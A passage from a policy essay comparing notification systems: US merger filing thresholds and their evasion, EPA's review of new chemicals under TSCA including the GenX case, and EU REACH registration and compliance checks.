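*The Effects of Dialysis Firm Consolidation on Patient Health* (Mahajan, Rubli and Garrido, 2026) finds a different cause of harm. It compares counties affected by 856 dialysis mergers with counties that had no merger. The merged companies closed clinics, patients missed treatments while they moved elsewhere, and deaths rose by about 4% in the year of the merger. Over the next five years, though, patients were hospitalized less often, partly because worse clinics had closed. The change in market concentration did not predict the effect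 on health.

The last finding matters for notification because the FTC identifies harmful mergers largely by market concentration. If the deaths come from sudden closures, reviewers should ask for a plan to move patients, and a filing that lists market shares would not contain the information they need.

I think the two studies are easier to reconcile than they look. Mahajan and colleagues pooled reported and exempt mergers, and the FTC had already forced sales in the most concentrated markets among the reported ones, which would hide a link between concentration and harm. Their central estimates also show a net loss, with lives lost valued at about $3.5 billion against $689 million saved on hospital care. But the studies point in opposite directions on hospital stays, so the $2.1 billion figure is much less certain than the finding that the FTC ignored almost every deal it wasn't told about.

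### Keeping a deal under the line

A threshold also gives companies a reason to make a deal look smaller. US law forbids them to structure a deal to avoid filing, with penalties that can exceed $42,000 a day. In the appendix to his 2019 paper, Wollmann expected little manipulation because of this law. He also noted that manipulation would be hard to detect because people like round prices, and 293 deals in his data were worth exactly $50 million.

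Since 2005, however, the threshold has changed every year and has seldom been a round number. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40% more deals than expected just below it. In a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they explain that the cluster moves each year with the threshold, and that it doesn't appear around the following year's threshold or in hotel and real estate deals, which are always exempt. This pattern is hard to explain unless some companies are deliberately avoiding the filing requirement.

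The contracts give an idea of how companies keep deals below the threshold. Buyers in these deals pay a lower premium over the target's value and more often promise sellers later payments that depend on results, which leaves room for judgment about what the deal is worth today. In return, sellers tend to get benefits such as an all-cash payment, a job for the chief executive or more generous insurance for the directors. Deals just below the threshold are also more likely to combine competitors in the same state, and in retail, prices of competing products rose after such deals.

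In *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, Aggarwal and Baxamusa studied publicly traded targets, whose market value anyone can see. They found no cluster of deals just below the reporting threshold, as one would expect if such clusters come from manipulated valuations. Even so, companies that made unreported deals then spent less on research and produced fewer patents than companies that made slightly larger, reported ones, so the harm doesn't depend on manipulation.

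Manipulation probably accounts for only a small part of the gap. According to *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, reviewing the suspicious deals would add 4% to 6% to the number of second requests. At recent levels that is two to four a year. Regulators should care about these missed deals, but most exempt mergers are exempt because they are small, and stricter policing of valuations would not make the purchase of a $4 million clinic reportable.

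### Drug projects and technology companies

A company may buy a rival's product before it reaches the market and then stop developing it. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) tested this in pharmaceuticals, where public records track each drug project through development. Buyers that already had a similar drug developed acquired projects at a 23.4% lower rate, and the effect was strongest where the buyer faced little competition. The paper estimates that 5.3% to 7.4% of drug acquisitions, or about 50 a year, are "killer acquisitions", and that these deals cluster just below the reporting threshold.

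The reporting threshold is about four times higher when the target has few assets or sales on its books, which is common for drug developers whose main property is a patent. *A New Era of Midnight Mergers* (Barrios and Wollmann, 2022) gives the thresholds at the time as $92 million for most deals and $376 million for these. A firm could therefore buy the developer of an unfinished drug for $300 million without filing.

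Drugs already on sale show a similar pattern. *Mergers that Matter* (Feng, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) studied acquisitions of patented brand-name drugs from 2007 to 2019. Net prices rose by 60% on average after deals below the threshold, but only slightly after deals above it.

Antitrust officials have extended the idea of killer acquisitions to technology companies, which Barnett (2024), in *"Killer Acquisitions" Reexamined*, calls hyperbole. Judging by the drug evidence, the criticism seems fair. A drug project has a clear purpose and a public record of whether trials continue, while a start-up's software may disappear because the buyer has built it into something else. Even in pharmaceuticals, fewer than one in ten acquisitions were killer acquisitions.

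In 2020 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft to list the purchases they had not reported over the previous decade. The FTC's *Non-HSR Reported Acquisitions by Select Technology Platforms, 2010–2019* (2021) counts 819, including 101 cases in which one of the five hired a large part of another firm's staff and 91 patent purchases. Of the 616 others worth at least $1 million, about two-thirds cost less than $25 million.

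Of the 616 deals, 94 were above the dollar threshold but did not have to be reported for other reasons, for instance because the target had small assets and sales or was a foreign firm with little US business. Lowering the threshold would not have brought them in. Counting debts that the buyer took on would have put three more deals above the threshold, and counting deferred payments to founders and key staff would have added nine. The FTC drew no conclusions about thresholds and did not assess whether any of the purchases did harm. The study does show that the agency needed compulsory orders and more than a year to learn of deals that the country's biggest companies had already completed.

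### How much review deters

The rise in mergers after 2001 is the most direct evidence of deterrence, but other evidence also suggests that companies respond to the chance of being noticed. Barrios and Wollmann used a separate rule that requires listed US companies to promptly announce any merger worth at least 10% of their assets. Among deals exempt from antitrust filing, the share between companies in the same industry dropped just above the 10% line, but it did not drop among deals the antitrust agencies already knew about. Managers seem to have avoided buying rivals when investors, and therefore the agencies, would hear about it.

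Lawyers for merging companies also consider the chance of detection. Barrios and Wollmann quote a practitioners' guide to exempt mergers: "the likelihood of detection also informs the transacting parties' antitrust strategy". They estimate that listed companies made $2.3 trillion of mergers between 2002 and 2016 without publishing any details of the individual deals.

In 2007 Deloitte surveyed lawyers for Britain's Office of Fair Trading about how often clients drop a merger plan. It concluded that for each merger the authorities blocked or altered, companies abandoned or changed at least five on competition grounds before the office knew of them. I would treat this ratio as a rough guide, because lawyers rely on memory, may overrate the effect of their own advice, and can't tell whether an abandoned merger would have done harm. Notification is also voluntary in Britain, so the survey measures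 deterrence by merger control as a whole, not by a duty to file.

Going through review once may also change how a company behaves afterward. Aggarwal and Baxamusa found that a buyer's unreported mergers cut investment and innovation more when they came before its reported merger than after it. They suggest that buyers behave better once the agencies know them, although a buyer's early deals may differ from its later ones in other ways. They did not find that listed companies avoided deals just above the threshold, so the prospect of filing does not seem to have deterred those companies.

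If notification works mainly by deterring companies, a short filing could be very useful even if staff rarely act on it, because companies would know that the agency could see the deal. Wollmann proposes a simpler form for small mergers. For dialysis, a list of the clinics each company owns would give a reviewer most of the necessary information. A short form would only keep deterring companies if the agency challenged enough of the deals it learned about. The FTC had blocked hundreds of clinic purchases by the time Wollmann studied the industry, so dialysis companies had good reason to take a filing seriously. Several US states have introduced notification for healthcare deals, and Australia made merger notification compulsory in 2026.

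## Notice without test data: new chemicals in the United States

A merger reviewer can learn a good deal from a short list of what each company sells and where. A reviewer of new chemicals has less to go on, because a chemical's structure, use and production volume don't directly show whether it damages the liver or causes cancer. Under TSCA, a company may file without having tested for either, so EPA usually has to predict the hazard, as it has since 1979. That record is long enough to compare how often EPA intervened before and after Congress changed the law in 2016, and an experiment from the early 1990s measured how many hazards the predictions missed.

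### What a company files

A company that wants to make or import a chemical that isn't on EPA's inventory of chemicals in commerce must send the agency a premanufacture notice. The notice includes the chemical's structure, intended uses, expected production volume, and estimates of how much will reach workers, air and water. The company must also submit the health and environmental data it already has and, according to EDF (the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group), any data it could reasonably obtain, but the law doesn't require it to run tests.

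Most companies run few or no tests on a new chemical before notifying EPA. In 1983 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which then advised Congress, found that about half of notices had no toxicity data. A decade later EPA (1993), in the final report of a joint project with the European Community, wrote that over half contained no test data of any kind. The National Academies note that when companies do send data, the data often cover nothing beyond acute toxicity, the effect of a single dose. Cancer and harm to a developing fetus take much longer to test for, and they are the effects a regulator would most want to know about.

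### How EPA predicts a hazard

EPA's main method is to look for similar chemicals that somebody has already tested. Suppose a company files a notice for a new solvent without toxicity data, and a tested chemical with almost the same structure damages rats' kidneys. Reviewers would assume the new solvent might too, and then estimate how much of it workers would breathe. They also consider what the body would turn the chemical into, and use equations to estimate properties such as how well it dissolves in water. Chemists call this approach structure–activity relationships.

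According to the 1993 report, a team of specialists first assessed each notice. Staff then met to decide whether to drop it, study it further, or, if the chemical belonged to one of more than 35 families that already worried EPA, move straight to restrictions. The longer study included a literature search and exposure estimates. After it, EPA could drop the notice, impose controls, or keep the chemical off the market until the company supplied test results.

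Until 2016, a mistake in the 90-day review was very hard to undo. Once manufacture began, EPA could no longer use its powers over new chemicals and had to rely on its powers over existing ones, which put a much heavier burden on the government. In TSCA's first 40 years, the agency issued only one final, enforceable rule under those powers, according to *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished*.

EPA has two main ways of restricting a chemical it allows onto the market. A consent order binds the company that filed the notice, and may limit releases, require protective equipment or demand tests by a certain date. A significant new use rule requires all other companies to notify EPA before making or using the chemical in ways the rule lists, such as without the controls in the order. Without such a rule, a competitor could start making the chemical with no limits once it was on the inventory. The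 order often takes effect before the rule does. Prero, Culleen and colleagues, in *Pesticides and Chemicals 2025 Annual Report*, counted 148 chemicals for which EPA had yet to propose a rule and 194 for which it had proposed but not finished one.

Since 2016, EPA has had to make one of five findings about every notice. If it finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company may go ahead. The other four findings are that the chemical presents an unreasonable risk, that it may present one, that EPA has too little information to judge, and that people or the environment will be substantially exposed to it. Each of these leads to restrictions or a bar on sale, so a lack of information is now a legal ground for restricting a chemical.

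### The low-volume exemption

Companies that plan to make no more than 10,000 kilograms a year can apply for a low-volume exemption from the full notice. EPA has 30 days by law to review the application, instead of the 90 days for a full notice. It may grant the exemption if it determines that the chemical will not present an unreasonable risk, and the grant covers only the company that applied.

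EPA now receives more exemption applications than full notices. In fiscal 2025, it received 229 applications, nearly all for the low-volume exemption, and 175 notices. Low-volume applications fell from 434 in fiscal 2014 to 221 in fiscal 2025, but their share rose because premanufacture notices fell faster, from 657 to 152.

Of the 2,661 exemption reviews that EPA completed between June 2016 and November 2025, it granted 2,113 and denied 370, and companies withdrew the other 178. The denial rate was 14% overall but varied widely by year. EPA denied none of the 309 applications it completed in fiscal 2019 and 119 of the 303 it completed in fiscal 2022. Some of the grants also involved EPA intervention, since the agency may withhold approval until the company adds limits on how it will use the chemical.

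The 10,000-kilogram limit, like the dollar threshold for mergers, is easy to apply but only loosely related to harm. Ten tonnes of a chemical that lasts for decades poses a different risk from ten tonnes of one that breaks down in a week. EPA responded in December 2024 by excluding PFAS, fluorinated chemicals that in many cases hardly break down in nature, from the exemption. According to Prero and colleagues, environmental and labor groups went to court the next month, arguing that some PFAS and other persistent chemicals could still get through by the faster routes. Chemical makers value the speed of those routes. The American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) points out that chip factories and battery makers depend on specialty chemicals made in small batches.

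### The intervention rate before and after 2016

From 1979 to June 21, 2016, companies sent EPA 40,151 premanufacture notices. The agency issued 1,729 consent orders, and 1,557 significant new use rules for chemicals that had no order. Companies withdrew another 2,082 notices when they faced EPA action. These 5,368 interventions equal about 13% of notices.

EPA's table also lists 764 significant new use rules that followed consent orders. The total excludes them because the 1,729 orders already cover the same chemicals, and counting those chemicals twice would raise the rate to 15%.

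Newer figures for the years since the amendment barely change the rates of 45% without withdrawals and 66% with them. By November 1, 2025, EPA had completed 2,357 reviews of notices. It allowed 790 chemicals without restrictions, allowed 1,055 with restrictions and kept 23 off the market, while 489 notices were withdrawn. Restricted and blocked chemicals therefore made up 46% of reviews, or 66% with withdrawals included. Each review appears in only one category.

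The new withdrawal count should be read with slightly more caution than the old one, which covered only notices withdrawn in the face of action. The new one covers every withdrawal, including those by companies that had run out of time. In *Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler, Ph.D* (2026), Engler, a former EPA chemist who now works for a law firm with chemical-industry clients, told the Senate that some clients abandoned a chemical because its market had vanished during a long review, and that one went into liquidation first. Slow review would stop a harmless product as readily as a harmful one.

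The 13% figure is an average over 37 years during which the rate kept climbing, so comparing it with the 46% to 66% under the new law overstates the law's effect. EPA's 1993 report counted action on over 1,800 of 21,500 notices through fiscal 1992, about 8%. Subtracting those totals from GAO's 2005 count of 3,500 actions on 32,000 chemicals gives a rate of about 16% for the years between. The same method gives about 23% for 2005 to June 2016. These tallies may define an action slightly differently, but the upward trend is clear. In the last three full fiscal years under the old law, EPA's table shows 652 interventions for 1,883 notices, or 35%.

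The fairer comparison is therefore between 35% and 46–66%, though the categories still differ somewhat. Before 2016, a chemical that went to market with only a significant new use rule counted as an intervention. Under the new categories, EPA can call a chemical unlikely to present an unreasonable risk, attach such a rule, and list the case under "without restrictions".

### Different results under the same law

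The rate has moved as much since 2016 as it did when the law changed.

| Fiscal year | Reviews completed | No restrictions | Restricted | Kept off the market | Withdrawn | Share with no restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 485 | 80 | 271 | 6 | 128 | 16% |
| 2018 | 262 | 42 | 151 | 0 | 69 | 16% |
| 2019 | 402 | 267 | 79 | 2 | 54 | 66% |
| 2020 | 319 | 177 | 92 | 1 | 49 | 55% |
| 2021 | 184 | 79 | 53 | 4 | 48 | 43% |
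| 2022 | 147 | 34 | 83 | 0 | 30 | 23% |
| 2023 | 145 | 20 | 86 | 0 | 39 | 14% |
| 2024 | 216 | 40 | 132 | 10 | 34 | 19% |
| 2025 | 148 | 27 | 101 | 0 | 20 | 18% |

In 2019 EPA let 267 of 402 new chemicals through without restrictions, and in 2023 only 20 of 145. The drop came mainly from a change in how officials read the words "reasonably foreseen" in the statute, which requires EPA to consider foreseeable uses as well as the ones the company intends. In 2019 EPA often cleared the intended use and covered the other foreseeable uses with a significant new use rule. In March 2021, under a new administration, it announced that it would stop doing this. Congress had not amended the statute, and new chemicals can't have become several times more dangerous in four years, though some of the drop may reflect which notices staff happened to finish in which year.

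Counting withdrawn notices as interventions, EPA intervened in 34% of the reviews it completed in 2019, about the same share as in the last years of the old law. Congress had since required EPA to make a finding on every notice, but a finding could be favorable, and for a while most were.

The numbers have stayed near the 2023 level since the administration changed again in 2025. In the first half of 2026, EPA made only 13 findings that a product was unlikely to present an unreasonable risk, two of them for genetically modified microorganisms, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026).

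The column for chemicals kept off the market still includes the nine orders from fiscal 2024 that the appeals court threw out. They concerned PFAS that form when the company Inhance treats plastic containers with fluorine gas. The court held that EPA could not use its power over new uses against a process the company had run for decades. Without the nine, EPA has kept 14 chemicals off the market in over nine years, or 0.6% of completed reviews, and nearly all of its influence comes through the conditions it places on chemicals it allows.

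Engler says that EPA usually restricts a chemical to the conditions the company described in its own notice. The order then prevents the company from relaxing those conditions later, and the matching rule binds its competitors. Neither changes the original plan, so a chemical that was dangerous under that plan would remain dangerous.

### How accurate the predictions were

The lack of test data would matter little if EPA's predictions were usually right. The 1993 project with the European Community was set up to check whether they were, and it was unusually well designed.

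Experts from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had suggested the comparison because by the late 1980s most rich countries required a minimum set of tests before a company could sell a new chemical, but the United States did not. The European authorities asked companies for permission to share their test results, and 107 agreed. The project then removed chemicals that EPA had seen before, which left 144.

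In autumn 1991 the European Commission sent EPA each chemical's name, physical form, melting point and, where available, its use. EPA's reviewers treated these like ordinary notices and delivered their predictions in March 1992. The Commission did not send the laboratory results until April, so the reviewers could not adjust their predictions to fit.

The reviewers' predictions matched the tests for acute effects 78% to 88% of the time. But most of the chemicals were harmless in any given test, so a reviewer who answered "harmless" every time would also have scored highly. A more useful measure is the share of hazardous chemicals the reviewers recognized, which can be calculated from EPA's detailed results.

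| Hazard in laboratory tests | Chemicals with the hazard | Of those, EPA missed |
|---|---|---|
| Poisonous in a single swallowed dose | 21 | 18 |
| Skin allergy | 28 | 19 |
| Skin irritation or burns | 22 | 8 |
| Eye irritation or burns | 39 | 13 |
| Moderate or worse harm from repeated doses | 30 | 15 |
| Genetic mutations | about 20 | 6 |

EPA predicted the right level of single-dose toxicity for 85% of the chemicals, but it gave a "low" rating to 18 of the 21 that European rules classified as harmful or toxic. At least six of the eight skin hazards it missed were corrosive, meaning they burn the skin.

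Some of this is unfair to EPA, which concentrated on long-term effects and did not normally predict acute ones. It made these predictions specially for the project. Acute effects are also cheap to test for and relatively easy to manage with labels and gloves. The set of chemicals included pesticides and drug ingredients, which EPA's reviewers rarely saw, but very few polymers, which they saw often.

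EPA's errors on repeated doses are harder to excuse, because it did predict those effects routinely. In the European tests, rats received the chemical for 28 days and were then examined for organ damage. EPA's predictions were too low for 29% of the chemicals and too high for 13%. Most of the errors were small, but EPA underrated, by at least one level, six of the eight chemicals that European rules classified as dangerous on repeated exposure.

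These results conflict with EPA's assurance to GAO that its models erred on the side of caution. The predictions did tend to exaggerate toxicity to fish, but when the project combined all the human health effects, it found that EPA had underrated 19% of chemicals and overrated 4%.

The predictions also covered more kinds of harm than the tests did. For 66 of the 144 chemicals, reviewers suspected an effect that the European tests didn't look for, including cancer (33 chemicals) and harm to fetal development (46). This worried European officials, because it meant that their files could miss the most serious hazards. But nobody tested those chemicals to see whether EPA was right, so we can't tell from the project how well EPA predicts cancer. The evidence on other long-term effects is slight. Six chemicals caused signs of nerve damage in the European tests, and EPA had predicted it for two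 of them.

Laboratory tests can also miss hazards. EPA argued that 12 of its predictions of mutation that looked like false alarms were correct, and that the tests had been insensitive to those types of chemical.

When EPA missed a mutagen, it was usually because no similar chemical had test data. Predicting from similar chemicals works best for small variations on familiar ones and worst for really new ones, whose consequences are also the hardest to foresee. EPA has collected much more data on related chemicals since 1993, so a repeat of the experiment might well go better. But EPA still relies on analogues, and new kinds of chemicals will always have fewer of them.

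The Americans and Europeans drew different lessons. EPA concluded that its approach identified chemicals of concern well enough, but that it should ask for particular tests where its predictions were weak. For instance, it should consider requiring a repeated-dose study when people would have moderate or high exposure. The Europeans, whose conclusions EPA also published, accepted predictions of how fast a chemical breaks down in nature and of its acute toxicity to fish, but not of irritation or allergies. They also objected that EPA's method depended on a small group of experts who had worked together for years, and that Europe's twelve national authorities could not have applied it consistently.

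Even a single agency may be inconsistent. Engler says a client once filed the same information twice and got two different answers. This is one anecdote from an interested party, but EPA could check for inconsistency at little expense by sending a sample of old notices through review again. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) concluded that EPA still needed a systematic process for assessing the program's performance.

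### GenX

The program's best-known failure involved GenX, a chemical that EPA's reviewers judged correctly. GenX is DuPont's trade name for a process for making fluoropolymers, the plastics that include Teflon, but people now use the name for the process's key ingredient. DuPont developed it to replace PFOA, an older PFAS that had been found in the blood of most Americans.

DuPont filed premanufacture notices for two forms of the new chemical in 2008. EPA's reviewers compared it with PFOA and related chemicals and concluded that it might persist in the environment, build up in living things and be toxic. In January 2009 EPA and DuPont signed a consent order that let DuPont make the chemical but required it to capture or destroy 99% of what would otherwise escape into air and water and to run more tests. Later studies in rats found tumors at high doses.

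DuPont made GenX at a plant near Fayetteville, North Carolina, on the Cape Fear River. Scientists from EPA and North Carolina State University began finding GenX in the river a few years after the order. In 2013 it averaged 631 parts per trillion at the downstream site where the Wilmington area drew its drinking water. EPA set a drinking-water limit of 10 parts per trillion in 2024, but announced plans a year later to withdraw it. Residents learned of the contamination from a local newspaper in June 2017.

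Chemours, which DuPont had spun off in 2015 and which now ran the plant, explained that most of the GenX had come from another production line, which had been creating it as an unwanted byproduct and discharging it since about 1980. TSCA's rules exempt byproducts of that kind from premanufacture notice, and the consent order didn't cover them. DuPont had been releasing the chemical for nearly three decades before it filed a notice for it.

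Notification failed to protect the river from GenX at the first of the four steps, because nobody had to file for the discharge that did most of the damage. A table of outcomes would still count GenX as a success, because EPA spotted the hazard and imposed a strict condition. A question on the form about whether the company already produced the chemical anywhere, including as waste, might have helped, whereas better toxicity data would not have. A sample of the river might also have helped, because it would have shown that the controls on the new line were not keeping GenX out of the water.

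In the Inhance case, the PFAS also came from an old process that the company ran for another purpose. A system that reviews new products does little to control old processes, even when they release the same chemical.

### Too strict or too lenient

Chemical companies complain that EPA restricts chemicals that pose hardly any danger. Engler told the Senate in March 2026, on behalf of an industry group called the Coalition for Chemical Innovations, that EPA restricts any chemical whose hazard is more than "low", even if the agency's own assessment finds no risk, because somebody might later use the chemical differently. Prero and colleagues, several of whom advise chemical companies, report that 84% of EPA's determinations on premanufacture notices in fiscal 2025 led to some regulation.

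Engler's example is a biodegradable laundry ingredient made from plants. EPA's only concern was harm to aquatic life. EPA restricted the ingredient even though Engler's firm, using EPA's own worst-case models, calculated that the known processing site would exceed the safe level only if it handled seven times the entire annual production.

Engler argues that such restrictions do harm even when they require nothing new of the manufacturer. Customers who buy a restricted chemical have to keep records to prove that they followed the terms, and a missing record can bring a penalty of nearly $50,000 a day. Many buy an older chemical instead. Older chemicals mostly escaped review, so a more toxic product can keep its customers. According to Engler, senior EPA officials replied that customers would eventually "get used to" restrictions on everything, but ten years later there is little sign that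 they have.

The point about older chemicals is a good one. A restriction counts toward the intervention rate even if it leads buyers back to a worse chemical. How often this happens is unknown, and lawyers chose the examples.

The fall in filings is easier to document. Premanufacture notices averaged about 617 a year from fiscal 2010 to 2015 and numbered 152 in fiscal 2025. On EPA's figures, notices that manufacture had begun fell from 398 in fiscal 2010 to 106 in fiscal 2025 (Engler gives 42 for 2025). Engler sees the decline as lost innovation, with companies selling new chemicals abroad or not at all. Some of it may be useful deterrence, if the missing chemicals include harmful ones. The counts don't show how much of the decline comes from each, and slow reviews would produce the same decline.

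The accuracy study supports part of EPA's caution. The predictions had rated half of the chemicals that did moderate or worse harm in the 28-day tests as having low toxicity, so a low rating is weak reassurance when a company supplies no tests. This is a reason to restrict untested chemicals until somebody tests them, but a much weaker reason to restrict chemicals with thorough data. Engler says EPA treats both the same way unless the tests show low hazard. He adds that companies have learned not to test, because testing neither shortens the review nor avoids the restriction. If he is right, EPA has weakened companies' incentive to supply the data that could have improved its files.

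Environmental groups have criticized EPA as too lenient since before the amendment. In *EPA IG report*, Denison (2010), a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, highlighted a finding by EPA's own inspector general that the program failed to assure protection. More recently, critics have complained that EPA lets companies sell new chemicals first and test them later. In August 2026, CHIPS Communities United and the Sierra Club sued over two chemicals used to make semiconductors (Bergeson, 2026, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*). Their lawyers at Earthjustice say EPA allowed immediate use even though it had identified possible cancer, nerve damage and "even sudden death" and admitted that it lacked the information to calculate the risks.

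Both chemicals are under consent orders, so EPA's table will list them as restricted. The orders require the companies to stop manufacturing after a set time unless EPA has received certain test results. Whether the orders count as catches depends on what happens to workers in the meantime and what the tests find.

Congress is considering changes to the law, and committees in both chambers had drafted bills by June 2026. Engler's coalition wants the bills to exclude uses that are merely hypothetical or that violate other laws from the definition of foreseeable uses. SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026) reported that in August more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the act, arguing that children would bear the consequences.

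## Test data without prior review: chemical registration in the European Union

EPA reviews every new chemical before it goes on sale, but it seldom has many test results to read. In the European Union, REACH requires a company to gather data before it sells a chemical, but the company can start selling before any official has judged whether the data are adequate. REACH also covers chemicals that were on sale long before it took effect in 2007. Companies registered those in stages up to 2018, so the European files include many older substances of the kind that largely escaped review in the United States.

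### What a registration file contains

Each company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it. The required data increase with the quantity, and each tonnage band adds to the requirements of the bands below it.

| Tonnes a year, per company | Main data the band adds |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Physical properties, skin and eye irritation, skin allergy, mutations in bacteria, poisoning from a single dose, short-term harm to water fleas and algae |
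| 10 to 100 | Mutations in mammalian cells, harm from repeated doses over 28 days, a first screen for effects on reproduction, short-term harm to fish |
| 100 to 1,000 | Harm from repeated doses over 90 days, harm to the developing fetus, long-term harm to aquatic life |
| 1,000 or more | Fuller studies of reproduction and fetal development |

These bands use quantity as a stand-in for risk, as TSCA's low-volume exemption does, and REACH counts the quantity company by company. Fifty importers who each bring in 900 kilograms of the same substance a year would together import 45 tonnes without any of them having to register it. Even in the top band, the rules call for a cancer study only in certain cases, so a complete file can still lack some of the evidence that European officials worried about after the 1993 comparison with EPA.

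Companies that register the same substance normally file together. A lead company submits the hazard data for the group, and the others add details such as their own tonnage and pay a share of the costs. This avoids repeating animal tests, but every company's registration can then rely on the same poor study. A company may leave the joint filing and submit its own data, for instance if it objects to the price. In 2025 ECHA inspected 13 of these separate filings and found almost all of them non-compliant, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* (2026).

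A company also doesn't have to run every test in the table to satisfy "no data, no market." It may argue that a test is unnecessary or impossible, use a computer prediction, or use test results from a similar substance, which chemists call read-across. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which runs Britain's version of REACH, encourages companies registering an enzyme to use data from other enzymes, according to its *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)*.

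Read-across uses the same reasoning as EPA's predictions from chemical structure. Under TSCA, though, a government scientist picks the comparison chemical before the new chemical goes on sale, while under REACH the company picks it and has a reason to prefer a harmless one.

A company that needs one of the most demanding animal studies for the upper two tonnage bands must propose it to ECHA and wait for a decision before running it, because the law tries to prevent needless animal testing. In the meantime, the company can register and sell the chemical with a testing plan in its file in place of the result. ECHA decided 115 of these proposals in 2025.

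### The check before a registration number

Once a company submits a file, ECHA has three weeks to check that it is complete. If something is missing, ECHA sets a deadline for supplying it and can reject the registration if the company misses it. If the file is complete, ECHA issues a registration number. The company may start manufacturing after three weeks unless ECHA tells it otherwise, so, as in merger review, it can proceed if the agency doesn't respond. Article 20 of *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* excludes the quality of the data from the check.

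Suppose a company plans to make 150 tonnes a year of a new plastic softener. It has no 90-day toxicity study, so it cites one on a related softener and attaches a page arguing that the two behave alike. The related chemical breaks down in the body into something harmless, but the new one breaks down into something that damages the testes. The file counts as complete because it has an entry for repeated doses and a justification, so the company gets its registration number. A toxicologist might reject the argument in an afternoon, but nobody at ECHA has to assess it before sales begin.

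REACH's defenders would answer that the test data are mainly for the companies rather than the regulator, because the law makes companies responsible for the safety of what they sell. Companies have to classify their chemicals, pass safety information to customers and, from ten tonnes a year, write an assessment of how people can use the substance safely. A company that runs a 90-day study and finds liver damage should change its label and its advice without waiting for an official. This is an advantage over a system in which nobody runs the study, but a company acts on a hazard only if its file reveals one, so the benefit depends heavily on the quality of the files.

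### What ECHA finds when it opens a file

Between 2009 and 2025 ECHA ran compliance checks on 16,100 registration files, 23.5% of all submitted, according to ChemRadar, a news service on chemical regulation. The files covered 2,380 substances, about seven files each, because of joint filing. Coverage is higher, at 34.5%, for substances that companies make or import in amounts above 100 tonnes a year, according to CIRS Group's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations*, a consultancy's summary of a report that ECHA published in June 2026. Nearly two-thirds of those substances have therefore never had a compliance check, although ECHA has screened all the high-tonnage files to decide which to check.

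In 2025 ECHA carried out 214 compliance checks, 190 of them full and 24 targeted, covering almost 1,200 files and 196 substances. It also adopted 208 decisions on compliance checks that year. Some of these probably relate to checks from the year before, since companies can comment on a draft decision before ECHA adopts it. Over the five years to 2025 it issued 1,198 such decisions, demanding 6,693 pieces of information, or an average of between five and six per decision.

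ECHA makes almost one demand for data per check, but it chooses files where it suspects a gap or a danger. It concentrates on the more serious hazards of high-tonnage chemicals, on groups of substances that already worry it, and on companies that left joint filings. The high ratio therefore shows that ECHA's suspicions are usually right, but it is weak evidence about the average file.

In 2025 ECHA followed up earlier demands for data on 241 substances. Companies had supplied the data for about 70% of them. ECHA, which cannot fine companies itself, referred the other 30%, roughly 72 substances, to national authorities for enforcement. In over 15% of cases, the new data led ECHA to recommend that national authorities consider further controls. That is roughly 25 to 40 substances, depending on whether the percentage refers to all 241 or only to those for which companies supplied data.

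These cases are the best evidence that the gaps matter. Companies had been selling these substances under valid registration numbers, and the missing results, when they arrived, suggested that a sizable minority might need tighter control. The rate among unchecked substances is presumably lower, because ECHA first checks those it is most concerned about, but there is no reason to expect it to be zero.

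### The German surveys

Learning about ordinary files requires checking all of them or a representative sample. German authorities came close to checking them all. Springer, Herrmann and colleagues (2015), in *REACH Compliance*, were able to assess 1,814 of 1,932 files on older chemicals registered at 1,000 tonnes or more a year. They left out files from companies that had joined another company's registration, since these would have repeated the same data.

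For each file, the screening covered eight properties that the rules require data on. Three concerned human health (mutations, harm from repeated doses, and harm to reproduction and development) and five the environment, such as whether the chemical builds up in living things. Each property was run through a standard decision tree and marked compliant, non-compliant, a testing proposal, or "complex", meaning the screening could not settle it.

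The screening classed 58% of files as non-compliant and 42% as complex. One of the 1,814 files passed on every property. Most of the non-compliant files fell short on only one or two of the eight properties. Common faults were testing a material that didn't match the registered substance and running a study that didn't follow the official method.

The single passing file is a poor summary of the results. A file missed the compliant group if even one property was unsettled, and the screening usually could not settle read-across or an argument for skipping a test. Such arguments are common. The German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), where Springer and colleagues worked, found that companies departed from the standard tests for about 70% of the properties it assessed.

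The institute then examined the complex cases in more depth. By the time of a 2018 workshop, it had rated 31% of the data on the largest-volume substances as compliant and 32% as non-compliant, averaged across the properties, with over a third still undecided. For chemicals between 100 and 1,000 tonnes, Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020) found that at least 24% of entries broke the requirements and could not reach a decision on another 31%.

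These averages allow a rough estimate of the second share in the catch rate, the chance that a harmful chemical's file contains evidence of the harm. If a hazard is equally likely to fall under any of the properties, the files for the largest-volume chemicals contain adequate data on it between 31% and 68% of the time. The range is wide because some cases are undecided. It could be too low, because a study that breaks the official method may still reveal liver damage, or too high, because a fully compliant file may contain nothing about cancer. Even the low end is about twice the 15% of American notices that came with any health or safety tests.

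So the EU's demand for data does produce data. The third step, in which a reviewer notices the hazard in time, looks much weaker. Companies can sell a chemical before reviewers check its file, and reviewers have not yet checked most files.

### From registration to restriction

If a check or a company's new data suggest danger, ECHA and the national authorities can ask a member state to evaluate the substance more closely. They can also give it an official hazard classification, which changes its label, or put it on a list of "substances of very high concern", which obliges companies to inform customers. The list consists mostly of chemicals that damage reproduction or that persist and build up in nature. The Commission can move a substance from that list to a second one, after which companies need permission for each use. This is a strict approval requirement in a law that otherwise works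 by registration. Finally, a restriction can ban or limit a substance across the EU.

CIRS Group's summary gives the numbers for 2021 to 2025:

| Step | Number in five years |
|---|---|
| First registrations by a company | 18,911 |
| Files covered by compliance checks | over 10,000 |
| Decisions demanding data | 1,198 |
| In-depth substance evaluations concluded | about 121 |
| Substances added to or revised in the official classification list | 202 |
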